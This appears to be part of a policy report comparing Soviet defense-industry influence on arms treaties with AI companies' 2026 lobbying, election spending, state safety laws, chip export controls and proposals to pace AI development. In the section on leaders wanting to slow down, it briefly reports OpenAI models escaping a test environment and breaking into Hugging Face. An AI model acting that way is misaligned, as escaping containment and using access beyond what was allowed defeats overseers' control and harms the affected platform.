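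### How the industry exerted influence

Soviet weapons usually began in design bureaus, state organizations of engineers that proposed projects to the ministries above them. Nine ministries ran the defense industry, including the Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft. The Military-Industrial Commission, a government body, coordinated the ministries, and a defense industry department of the Communist Party's Central Committee supervised them. Major programs needed a joint decision by the Central Committee and the government.

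Former industry managers held some of the posts that approved the industry's requests. Dmitry Ustinov, a longtime manager of arms production, became defense minister in 1976. Makhmut Gareev, a deputy head of the General Staff, later said the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy." Vitaly Kataev, a senior official in the party's defense industry department, told American interviewers that a few party secretaries and the defense minister had decided on the SS-20 missile alone. In his account, reported in the volume edited by Gassert and colleagues, they heard from no independent experts, but design bureaus and factories pressured them heavily.

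Secrecy made the industry's claims hard to challenge. For decades the government told the public that it spent about 20 billion rubles a year on defense, but in 1989 it put the figure at 77.3 billion. Diplomats and civilian economists could hardly question the cost of a missile without reliable figures for missile spending.

Factory directors had much less power than ministers. Command Economies Research's *Conversion of Military Industry to Civilian Production in the USSR* (1992), a study for the Pentagon, argues that Western observers exaggerated the managers' influence. Military representatives in each plant inspected its products and bargained over prices, and one deputy director was usually a KGB colonel. A director whose plant made one component of a missile also depended on his ministry for orders and supplies.

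### Why estimates of its size differ

In 1990 Soviet officials said the defense industry accounted for 6 to 8 percent of the country's economic output. Independent Soviet economists estimated that military needs took 20 to 25 percent, or about 200 billion rubles. These figures partly measure different things, since military needs include soldiers' pay as well as weapons. Officials also left out some research and preparations for wartime production.

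Prices caused much of the remaining disagreement, because the government set them low for weapons. A MiG-23 jet engine cost 400,000 rubles inside the country, while foreign buyers offered $2 million. According to Command Economies Research, military goods made up about 30 percent of Soviet machinery output in 1988 at official prices but more than 60 percent at world prices.

The number of people who worked on weapons is equally uncertain. The defense ministries made all of the country's television sets, and nearly a fifth of their enterprises made only civilian goods, while many plants under civilian ministries did military work. At the Kommunar factory in Kharkov, television sets accounted for half the value of production but occupied only a tenth of the employees, and the other 18,000 or so worked on military orders. Officials expected defense cuts to eliminate 1.1 million jobs in 1990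 and 1991. If employment fell in proportion to weapons production, which the government planned to cut by almost 20 percent, between five and six million people were doing military work. This is a rough estimate, because plants could also have shed workers for other reasons.

### Lev Zaikov's group

The Soviet defense industry had a formal role in arms control. In 1969 the party leadership set up a commission to supervise the talks with the United States, with members from the Central Committee, the defense and foreign ministries, the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission. Savel'yev and Detinov, who both took part in this work, call it the "Big Five" in their book of that name. A working group of lower-ranking officials, known as the Five, drafted the negotiating positions. American contractors had no comparable right to help write their government's proposals.

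Under Gorbachev, Lev Zaikov led the commission and was also the party secretary responsible for the defense industry. Holloway describes a paper on nuclear arms that Zaikov signed with the defense minister and the head of the KGB, among others. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) calls Zaikov a close ally of Gorbachev and lists his promotion among the steps Gorbachev took to control security policy. Zaikov's two jobs could have given the industry a veto over treaties, but as its representative in the talks he owed his position to the leader who wanted the agreements.

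Much of what historians know about the group comes from Kataev, who kept his own notes and copies of official documents. The Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* lists material on both the commission and its working group. His collection is unusually detailed, but it contains only what one party official saw and chose to keep. The General Staff's archives remain closed, so historians rely largely on memoirs and interviews for the military's side of the disputes.

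### How far to tie agreements to SDI

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on Kataev's papers, describes how Soviet defense industry ministries and design bureaus were quick to use SDI to win support for their own programs. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The industry pressed ahead anyway, and in July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programs, one for ground-based missile defenses and one for space weapons. Most of the projects in them predated the decision. The space program even included the Mir space station, probably because inclusion made its funding more secure.

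The industry's space weapons soon got in the way of Gorbachev's diplomacy. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he offered deep cuts in missiles if Reagan would limit SDI. Reagan refused. The Soviet Defense Ministry, represented by Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had accepted the elimination of intermediate-range missiles in Europe only as part of this package. A separate INF treaty would eliminate those missiles without the rest of the package.

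Several people urged Gorbachev to separate an INF agreement from the dispute over SDI. Velikhov and another physicist, Roald Sagdeev, doubted that SDI would work, and the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov publicly called for progress on arms control even without a deal on SDI. Savranskaya and Blanton, whose chapter in the INF volume is the fullest account of these disputes, give most credit to a memorandum of February 25, 1987, by Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev. Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev had to sign an INF agreement soon if he wanted a larger treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was still president. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, agreed the next day. Senior officers disliked the decision, but at first none wanted to oppose the party leader openly.

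The industry's technical expertise also gave it less influence over Gorbachev than it might have had over another leader. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok cites a minister who recalled that Gorbachev showed little interest in missile technology at a 1987 meeting on the Soviet response to SDI. Engineers could explain a weapon's capabilities, but Gorbachev cared more about its effect on the negotiations.

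The Skif space laser program shows how quickly Gorbachev's priorities changed. In 1985 the government ordered the industry to launch a mock-up as early as 1986. By February 1987 the spacecraft was nearly ready, but a state commission canceled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The launch went ahead in May, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. By September work on its successor had stopped.

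The industry did get other work. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile defense, such as decoys and faster-burning rockets. The resulting programs went to the same two ministries that had run the 1985 programs. Podvig gives a military reason for this work, although it looks like a side payment for accepting arms control. He says the countermeasures were cheap and used familiar technology, so they reassured Soviet leaders that they could reduce their missile forces even if SDI continued. The leadership approved the programs in the summer of 1987, after it had separated INF from SDI. Their approval therefore cannot explain the separation, although the early studies may have contributed to it.

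The industry also won a later dispute. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to cancel the IS-MU, an antisatellite weapon, to strengthen its position in the talks. Industry officials replied that the country might need the weapon to destroy American satellites, or could use it as a bargaining chip. The IS-MU entered service in April 1991.

### The Oka missile

The Soviet military was proud of the Oka, a new mobile missile that NATO called the SS-23. Its declared range was 400 kilometers, below the INF Treaty's 500-kilometer threshold, but the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all 239 of the missiles.

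Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted limits on shorter-range missiles in principle when he met Secretary of State George Shultz in Moscow on April 13, 1987. Gorbachev confirmed the concession the next day, after Shultz warned that the United States would otherwise deploy similar missiles in Europe. Akhromeyev normally attended such meetings, but he and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko later wrote that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had deliberately left him out. He arrived after the conversation had moved on to long-range weapons. Press reports gave the impression that he had been there throughout.

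Shevardnadze disputed this in his memoirs, writing that Akhromeyev had sat beside Gorbachev during the talks on these missiles and must have known who approved the decision. The transcripts support Akhromeyev. Without them, historians would have had to choose between the accounts of two men who both had reason to blame someone else for an unpopular concession.

The recorded protests came mostly from officers, not from the missile's designers or manufacturers. Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov called the decision a "state crime" inside the Central Committee building. A few weeks later Mathias Rust, a West German, flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses to central Moscow. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, who was more loyal. Other officers kept raising the issue until party officials threatened to discipline them. According to Akhromeyev, the military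 gave in only about a week before the Washington summit where Gorbachev signed the treaty.

The objectors lost largely because Gorbachev could decide who attended a meeting and who kept his job. They were also reluctant to wreck the whole treaty, because it would remove the Pershing II, the American missile they feared most. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says* reported that Akhromeyev himself endorsed the treaty at a parliamentary hearing.

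Kataev's papers complicate the military's argument that the Oka did not belong in the treaty. On October 16, 1987, Zaikov's group discussed whether to tell the Americans the missile's true range. Soviet forces had tested it only to 400 kilometers, but a modified version could reach 600. The officials who prepared the meeting recommended keeping this secret. They also suggested lowering the treaty's threshold from 500 to 400 kilometers, which would have covered the missile the United States was developing to replace its short-range Lance. The final treaty kept the threshold at 500.

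Some Russian experts later claimed that the Soviet Union had given up the Oka in return for an American promise not to build the new Lance. American negotiators did not recognize any such trade. Chekov (2024) recounts in *Five Years without the INF Treaty* that Gorbachev complained about the new Lance to Secretary of State James Baker in May 1989, and that Baker's aide Rozanne Ridgway replied that the INF talks had not covered it. The United States canceled the new Lance a year later, but Chekov attributes this to political changes in Europe. The Soviet military and defense industry continued to cite the Oka as proof that the treaty had been unfair.

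### Konversiya

Conversion began before the large military cuts. In 1988 the government broke up a failing civilian ministry that made equipment for food processing and light industry, and gave its roughly 250 plants to the defense ministries, so the defense industry grew at first. In December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 people and convert much of the defense industry. The government then planned to cut military spending by 14 percent and weapons production by almost 20 percent over two years.

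The Soviet conversion program, konversiya, was supposed to use this spare capacity to make consumer goods. The Military-Industrial Commission, the Defense Ministry and the state planning agency wrote the plan, so the industry helped design its own conversion. The draft of September 1990 covered more than 400 defense enterprises and 100 others. The civilian share of the defense ministries' output was to rise from 40 percent in 1988–89 to 65 percent in 1995. Their annual production of consumer goods was to grow from 29 billion rubles in 1989 to more than 70 billion. The plan also called for medical equipment, farm machinery, computers and civilian aircraft.

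Most of the money would have expanded the industry. Of 40 billion rubles in planned investment, 31 billion was for new factories and production lines and only 8.9 billion for refitting existing ones. The plan set aside 800 million rubles to retrain and support displaced workers, a very small share, as in the American program.

The table compares the plan's targets with early results. The two columns may use different base years.

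| Goods from defense plants | Planned increase by 1995 | Increase in the first nine months of 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| All consumer goods, in rubles | about 100% | 25% |
| Color television sets | 60% | 15% |
| Radio sets | 20% | 8% |
| Tape recorders | 4% | 9% |

Defense plants' civilian output grew much faster in rubles than in units, mainly because prices rose. One defense plant charged 3,412 rubles for a farm pump that a civilian plant had sold for 180. Command Economies Research found that only five or six of the 400 defense enterprises in the program had fully converted by late 1990. Plants were making 23 of the 120 new types of civilian goods in the plan.

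The desire to keep conversion reversible explains part of this failure. Plants held on to idle military equipment, and the ministries spread the cuts over many factories instead of closing a few, so civilian products had to cover the overhead of unused weapons lines. The study was written for a Pentagon office that wanted to know how easily the Soviet Union could rearm, which may be why it emphasizes this motive. But more than 40 directors of large defense plants openly asked to keep central supplies and state-funded research so that the country could maintain its defenses. The CIA's *USSR Review* (1988) had also judged that much of the military-industrial establishment wanted limited reforms instead of deeper ones.

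Conversion would have been difficult even if every manager had wanted it. Much of the machinery was too specialized, and one defense manager estimated that plants could switch only 3 to 4 percent of their fixed assets to consumer goods. Civilian products also earned less than weapons. The Votkinsk plant, which had built the SS-20, needed a state subsidy to make baby carriages and washing machines. Three plants in the Sverdlovsk region independently started making washing machines, although a nearby factory already produced half a million a year. The collapse of central planning also made parts hard to find.

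The Soviet Union broke up before the plan's term ended. In 1992 the official who had led the drafting told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tough Conversion for Russia's Armsmakers*, that the plan had effectively been shelved. By then he was writing another one for Russia.

### Oleg Baklanov and the August 1991 coup

On August 19, 1991, eight officials calling themselves the State Committee on the State of Emergency tried to take power from Gorbachev, but the coup failed within three days. Two of the eight came from the defense industry. Oleg Baklanov started as a fitter in a Kharkov military factory, ran the Ministry of General Machine Building from 1983 to 1988, and then became the party secretary in charge of conversion. Alexander Tizyakov led an association of state enterprises whose founding congress had drawn 300 directors to Sverdlovsk in 1989.

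Baklanov had publicly defended Gorbachev's disarmament policy and supported retraining workers. In September 1991 a Defense Ministry official, Leonid Ivashov, said that Baklanov had done so against his own convictions. Ivashov may have been right, but he was speaking two weeks after the coup, when it was easy to reinterpret Baklanov's earlier statements. In 1990 Baklanov had told a party congress that further cuts in weapons production should wait for new treaties and new steps by the West, so he was objecting to unilateral cuts rather than to treaties.

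The coup's timing suggests that its main cause was concern over the future of the Soviet state. On August 20, Gorbachev and leaders of several republics were due to sign a new union treaty that would have moved much of Moscow's power to the republics. Defense managers had a direct interest in preventing this, because their industry depended on central ministries and on suppliers all over the country. Directors had already complained about local authorities interfering in their plants, and Tizyakov's association had opposed a privatization plan.

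Economic collapse gave the coup plotters another reason to act. Some plants could no longer pay wages, and suppliers were ignoring their orders. Arms control had contributed to these problems, since the government cited the INF Treaty as one reason for cutting military spending. But Gorbachev had signed START I less than three weeks before the coup, and the plotters did not repudiate it. In their appeal to the Soviet people, they promised to honor the country's international commitments. They wanted foreign governments to accept them, so the promise may not reflect what they believed. Still, there is much better evidence that they wanted to save the union and central control of the economy than that they wanted to undo a treaty.

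The defense industry was divided in August 1991. Command Economies Research distinguishes three groups: hard-liners such as Tizyakov; managers who stayed loyal to Gorbachev, including Arkady Volsky, the head of an industrialists' union; and others who were mainly looking for new business. Baklanov's part in the coup therefore shows that a senior representative of the industry was willing to use force, not that the industry as a whole was.

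### Western aid after the collapse

When the Soviet Union ended, thousands of its weapons scientists were short of money and had knowledge that other governments might buy. In late 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar got Congress to pass a law letting the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. In 1992, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which in 1994 began paying weapons scientists to do civilian research. Some American money also went to converting weapons plants, though Congress later ended that use of the Nunn-Lugar funds.

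This aid came too late to influence Soviet decisions on the INF Treaty or START I. Western governments also gave it mainly to reduce a danger to themselves, so a scientist who could design a warhead had a stronger claim to it than any of the thousands of machinists who had lost their jobs.

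## Lobbying and election records of the AI industry

The Nixon files and Kataev's papers took decades to become public, and outsiders have no comparable record of what AI executives tell officials in private. The evidence up to December 2026 consists of lobbying disclosures, election filings and public statements. Most of it is about domestic safety law, meaning the state and federal rules on how companies test, secure and report on their models. Some of it is about export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and very little is about international limits on AI development.

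### Federal lobbying

Some AI companies steeply increased their spending on federal lobbying in 2026. The table combines four tallies of disclosure filings: Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026); Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times; POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026); and the Meta figure from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

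| Period in 2026 | Who spent it | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations | $20 million | Issue One |
| January–June | Google | about $6.5 million | Digi.no |
| January–June | Microsoft | about $5 million | Digi.no |
| January–June | Anthropic | $3.53 million | Digi.no |
| January–June | OpenAI | $2.22 million | Digi.no |
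| July–September | Meta | $5.9 million | Gold |
| July–September | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | about $7.5 million | POGO |

Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of the year and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. But Meta spent more in one quarter than OpenAI and Anthropic combined spent in six months. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

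The tallies don't fully agree. POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending for that quarter at $3.17 million and reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia, so a total of $6.1 million is very unlikely. One tally may include payments to outside lobbying firms that the other omits.

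As with the contractors' spending on missile defense, the filings do not divide the money by subject or record which side a company took. The companies disagree about regulation, so a rising total does not measure resistance to it. Anthropic's spending grew in the same months that its chief executive, Amodei, was proposing a federal law on testing the most advanced models (*Policy on the AI Exponential*).

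### Two super PAC networks

The industry has put far more money into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofit groups before the 2026 midterms. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. The center, which wants tighter limits on such spending, argues that the donors copied the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to prevent strict regulation.

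The total combines money from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

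Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the group, on condition that none of the money went to elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because funding a group's policy work can leave its other donors free to pay for campaigns.

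AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle. The two networks had spent $50.7 million by the end of the primaries, about two fifths of it on a single candidate.

### Alex Bores and the November results

That candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

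After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

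In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, though some Republicans it had backed also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

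These results are a poor measure of influence on policy. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one. Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not elect an opponent of safety rules. Candidates in safe seats would probably have won without help, but they may still listen to a group that supported them.

The spending could also have influenced people who were not running. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that decision would not appear in election returns. A legislator who saw voters turn against data centers might instead conclude that opposing the industry was popular. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow bills and votes after the election, as the roll-call studies did for weapons.

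### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main aim is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state rules. Supporters of preemption argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). They have had trouble getting it through Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

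States continued to pass AI safety laws. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028.

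Opponents of state regulation within the industry therefore seem to have weakened one California law without stopping the wider trend. Newsom had his own objections to SB 1047, so the companies' opposition may not have caused the veto. The later laws do not cap training compute or stop a company from developing a more capable model. A company could comply with all of them without slowing its development, so its acceptance of them is limited evidence of how it would respond to an international cap.

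The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start," while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

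### Chip export controls

Export controls are the closest existing example of an international restriction that reduces an AI company's sales. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It imposed these rules unilaterally, and they limit China's computing power without limiting AI development in the United States.

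Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, has openly campaigned against the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent about 40 minutes of a podcast interview in April 2026 defending sales to China. According to *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit* (Barry, 2026), Huang argued that China already has enough computing power for whatever it wants to do, so additional sales change little. He said that if Nvidia cannot sell there, developers will build on chips from China's Huawei, and Chinese models designed for those chips will become the standard in much of the world. He compared this outcome to the decline of the American telecommunications industry after the 1990s.

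Barry, who invests in defense technology, thinks this position is defensible but accuses Huang of avoiding the question of what a seller owes its country. He contrasts Huang with J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, who led a Pentagon task force on export controls in 1976. The task force recommended controlling critical technologies instead of finished products, and Congress largely adopted the idea in 1979. Bucy thus helped design restrictions on his own industry's exports, although he did so at the government's invitation and had a say in where the limits fell.

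The government has loosened the chip rules since Nvidia's campaign began. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China to comply with earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The government reversed course in July, after Huang met Trump. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. Under a January 2026 Commerce Department rule, officials would review H200 license applications case by case instead of presuming denial, but Nvidia's most advanced chips stayed off limits. In late May, Barry said that controls were still in force and that the administration had no unified position on chip exports.

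This sequence is the strongest sign that an AI company changed an international restriction. Huang had access to President Trump, asked for looser rules, and got them twice. But Trump was also negotiating with China over trade and wanted a share of the revenue, so the order of events does not show how much Huang's arguments mattered. Nvidia also did not get everything it wanted.

Anthropic, by contrast, has supported export controls on chips. The Decoder describes Amodei's June essay as favoring an alliance of democracies that uses export controls against authoritarian states. Barry writes that Anthropic also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that doing so may have helped its brand. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so its support for the controls is weak evidence that it would accept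 a cap on its own training.

Export controls can also affect model developers directly. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls.

### Leaders who say they want to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said afterward that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei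 signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

Amodei (2026) went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

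Critics doubted the motive behind the proposal. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August by saying that it depends on what the regulation contains (Fortune, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that slowing down voluntarily might save the companies from a harsher law. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause.

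Some companies have taken voluntary steps, which they can reverse whenever they choose. OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face breach, and Altman put off selling shares to the public, citing safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken.

AI companies' political spending does not always match their leaders' statements. Anthropic and its chief executive, Amodei, have funded advocacy for domestic safeguards, which is consistent with his statements. Altman supports pacing development, while OpenAI's president helps fund Leading the Future, a network that opposes state safety laws. Those positions are compatible if Altman wants national or international rules in place of state ones, but the national rules that Leading the Future wants are light and would be unlikely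 to slow development much. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, but that signature evidently does not commit the company, which had earlier given more than $85 million to the American Edge Project. That group ran advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation," according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

Nearly every side cites competition with China. Leading the Future's allies use it to argue against state laws, Sacks to argue against slowing down, Amodei to argue for export controls, and Huang to argue against them. An agreement that bound China would answer Sacks's objection and remove Amodei's condition. It would not help Huang, since a cap on training could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips in both countries.

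### The antitrust suit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. The plaintiffs claim that the executives' public endorsements, together with the July statement, amounted to such an agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

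The plaintiffs object only to private coordination, not to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. The suit would therefore not prevent governments from imposing the same slowdown by law or treaty.

Amodei had foreseen that antitrust law could hinder talks among the companies, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate them "or at least enable" them by granting a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

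The legal risk gives companies that sincerely want to slow down a reason to prefer a government limit to a private agreement. Less sincere companies can cite the same risk as a respectable excuse for continuing. The waiver request is therefore better evidence of intent than the endorsements, since a company that only wanted good publicity had little need to ask permission to coordinate.

### No treaty to lobby against

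No AI company is on record as lobbying for or against a specific international limit on AI development. The July statement comes closest, but it calls for the tools to slow down, not for a cap. According to Fudan University's summary, an Anthropic report describes a pause as workable only if leading laboratories in several countries stop together, under verification, with the United States and China taking part. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American officials use their existing AI dialogue with China to prepare guidelines and verification measures.

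Outside researchers have proposed agreements that would cap the scale of training and track AI chips, but governments are not negotiating a text. The companies' silence about such limits is therefore even weaker evidence of their views than the contractors' silence about SALT II, whose terms the contractors could read. A company can support pacing AI development in general without knowing how much training compute a treaty would allow, whether foreign inspectors would enter its data centers, or whether it would have to abandon a partly trained model.

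Domestic fights are an imperfect substitute for this missing evidence. Leading the Future's donors oppose a patchwork of state rules. Some of them might accept a single international standard more readily, or might oppose it much harder because it would cost them more. If governments produce a draft, lobbying filings should soon show which companies are discussing it with officials, but not what the companies ask for.

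## Where the comparison between defense contractors and AI companies holds and fails

No AI company has yet had a treaty to fight, so some of the evidence has to come from the contractors' record. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) examined the value of such evidence by reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early control of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, but not the behavior of the companies that built the weapons.

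Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, and that private firms lead its development, whereas governments took control of nuclear technology early. Hatz argues that much of the analogy's value doesn't depend on close similarity, because researchers can also use it to borrow concepts or learn from failures. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Countries could reject an AI treaty for the same reason, even if chips have little in common with uranium.

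Hatz also notes that no one can observe what would have happened otherwise, and that there has been only one nuclear age. The contractors' record has the same weakness. Its treaties involved the same two governments and many of the same companies, so they are closer to one case than to several independent ones. The record can disprove sweeping claims, such as that an arms industry always defeats limits on its products, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely AI companies are to defeat limits on theirs. It is most useful for identifying the conditions that kept contractors quiet, which may or may not exist in the AI industry.

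### Customers, capital and shareholders

Contractors probably kept quiet partly because they feared offending the Pentagon, which was usually their largest customer. AI companies have less to fear. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense vendors then had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work (Fortune, 2026).

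Anthropic's direct loss from the Pentagon's blacklisting was small. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*, the company's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, at most 1.4 percent of a year's revenue at the time, and the Pentagon had paid only $2 million. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that executives feared larger losses through other customers, warning that the company could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. Anthropic was suing at the time, so it had reason to emphasize the damage. Quartz found that the number of clients spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic more than doubled after February.

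A mass market therefore strengthens resistance, since a company can defy its government and keep growing. Similarly, AT&T could leave missile defense because it earned most of its money from telephones. But a government can hurt an AI company without being its customer. After Washington forced Anthropic to suspend two models in mid-2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic prepared for its share sale lists government action as a business risk.

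AI companies also have much more private capital at stake than contractors did, since the Pentagon paid for most weapons development. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips. It owes much of this money even if its customers use little. Most customers can leave at short notice, and in June 2026 their contracts covered only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic therefore has a strong motive to resist anything that slows its growth. It is in no immediate danger, since it has $131 billion in cash on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

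Martin Marietta had other missiles and rockets to sell when the INF Treaty banned the Pershing II. Google and Microsoft likewise have other businesses, but Anthropic sells only AI, so a limit on AI would threaten it more.

More people would share the losses from an AI limit than from a missile treaty. In the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, for tasks such as coding and accounting. Civilian businesses had no comparable use for missiles such as the Minuteman. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse but companies' political influence as reversible. If these judgments are right, opposition to a limit could last longer among users than among lobbyists.

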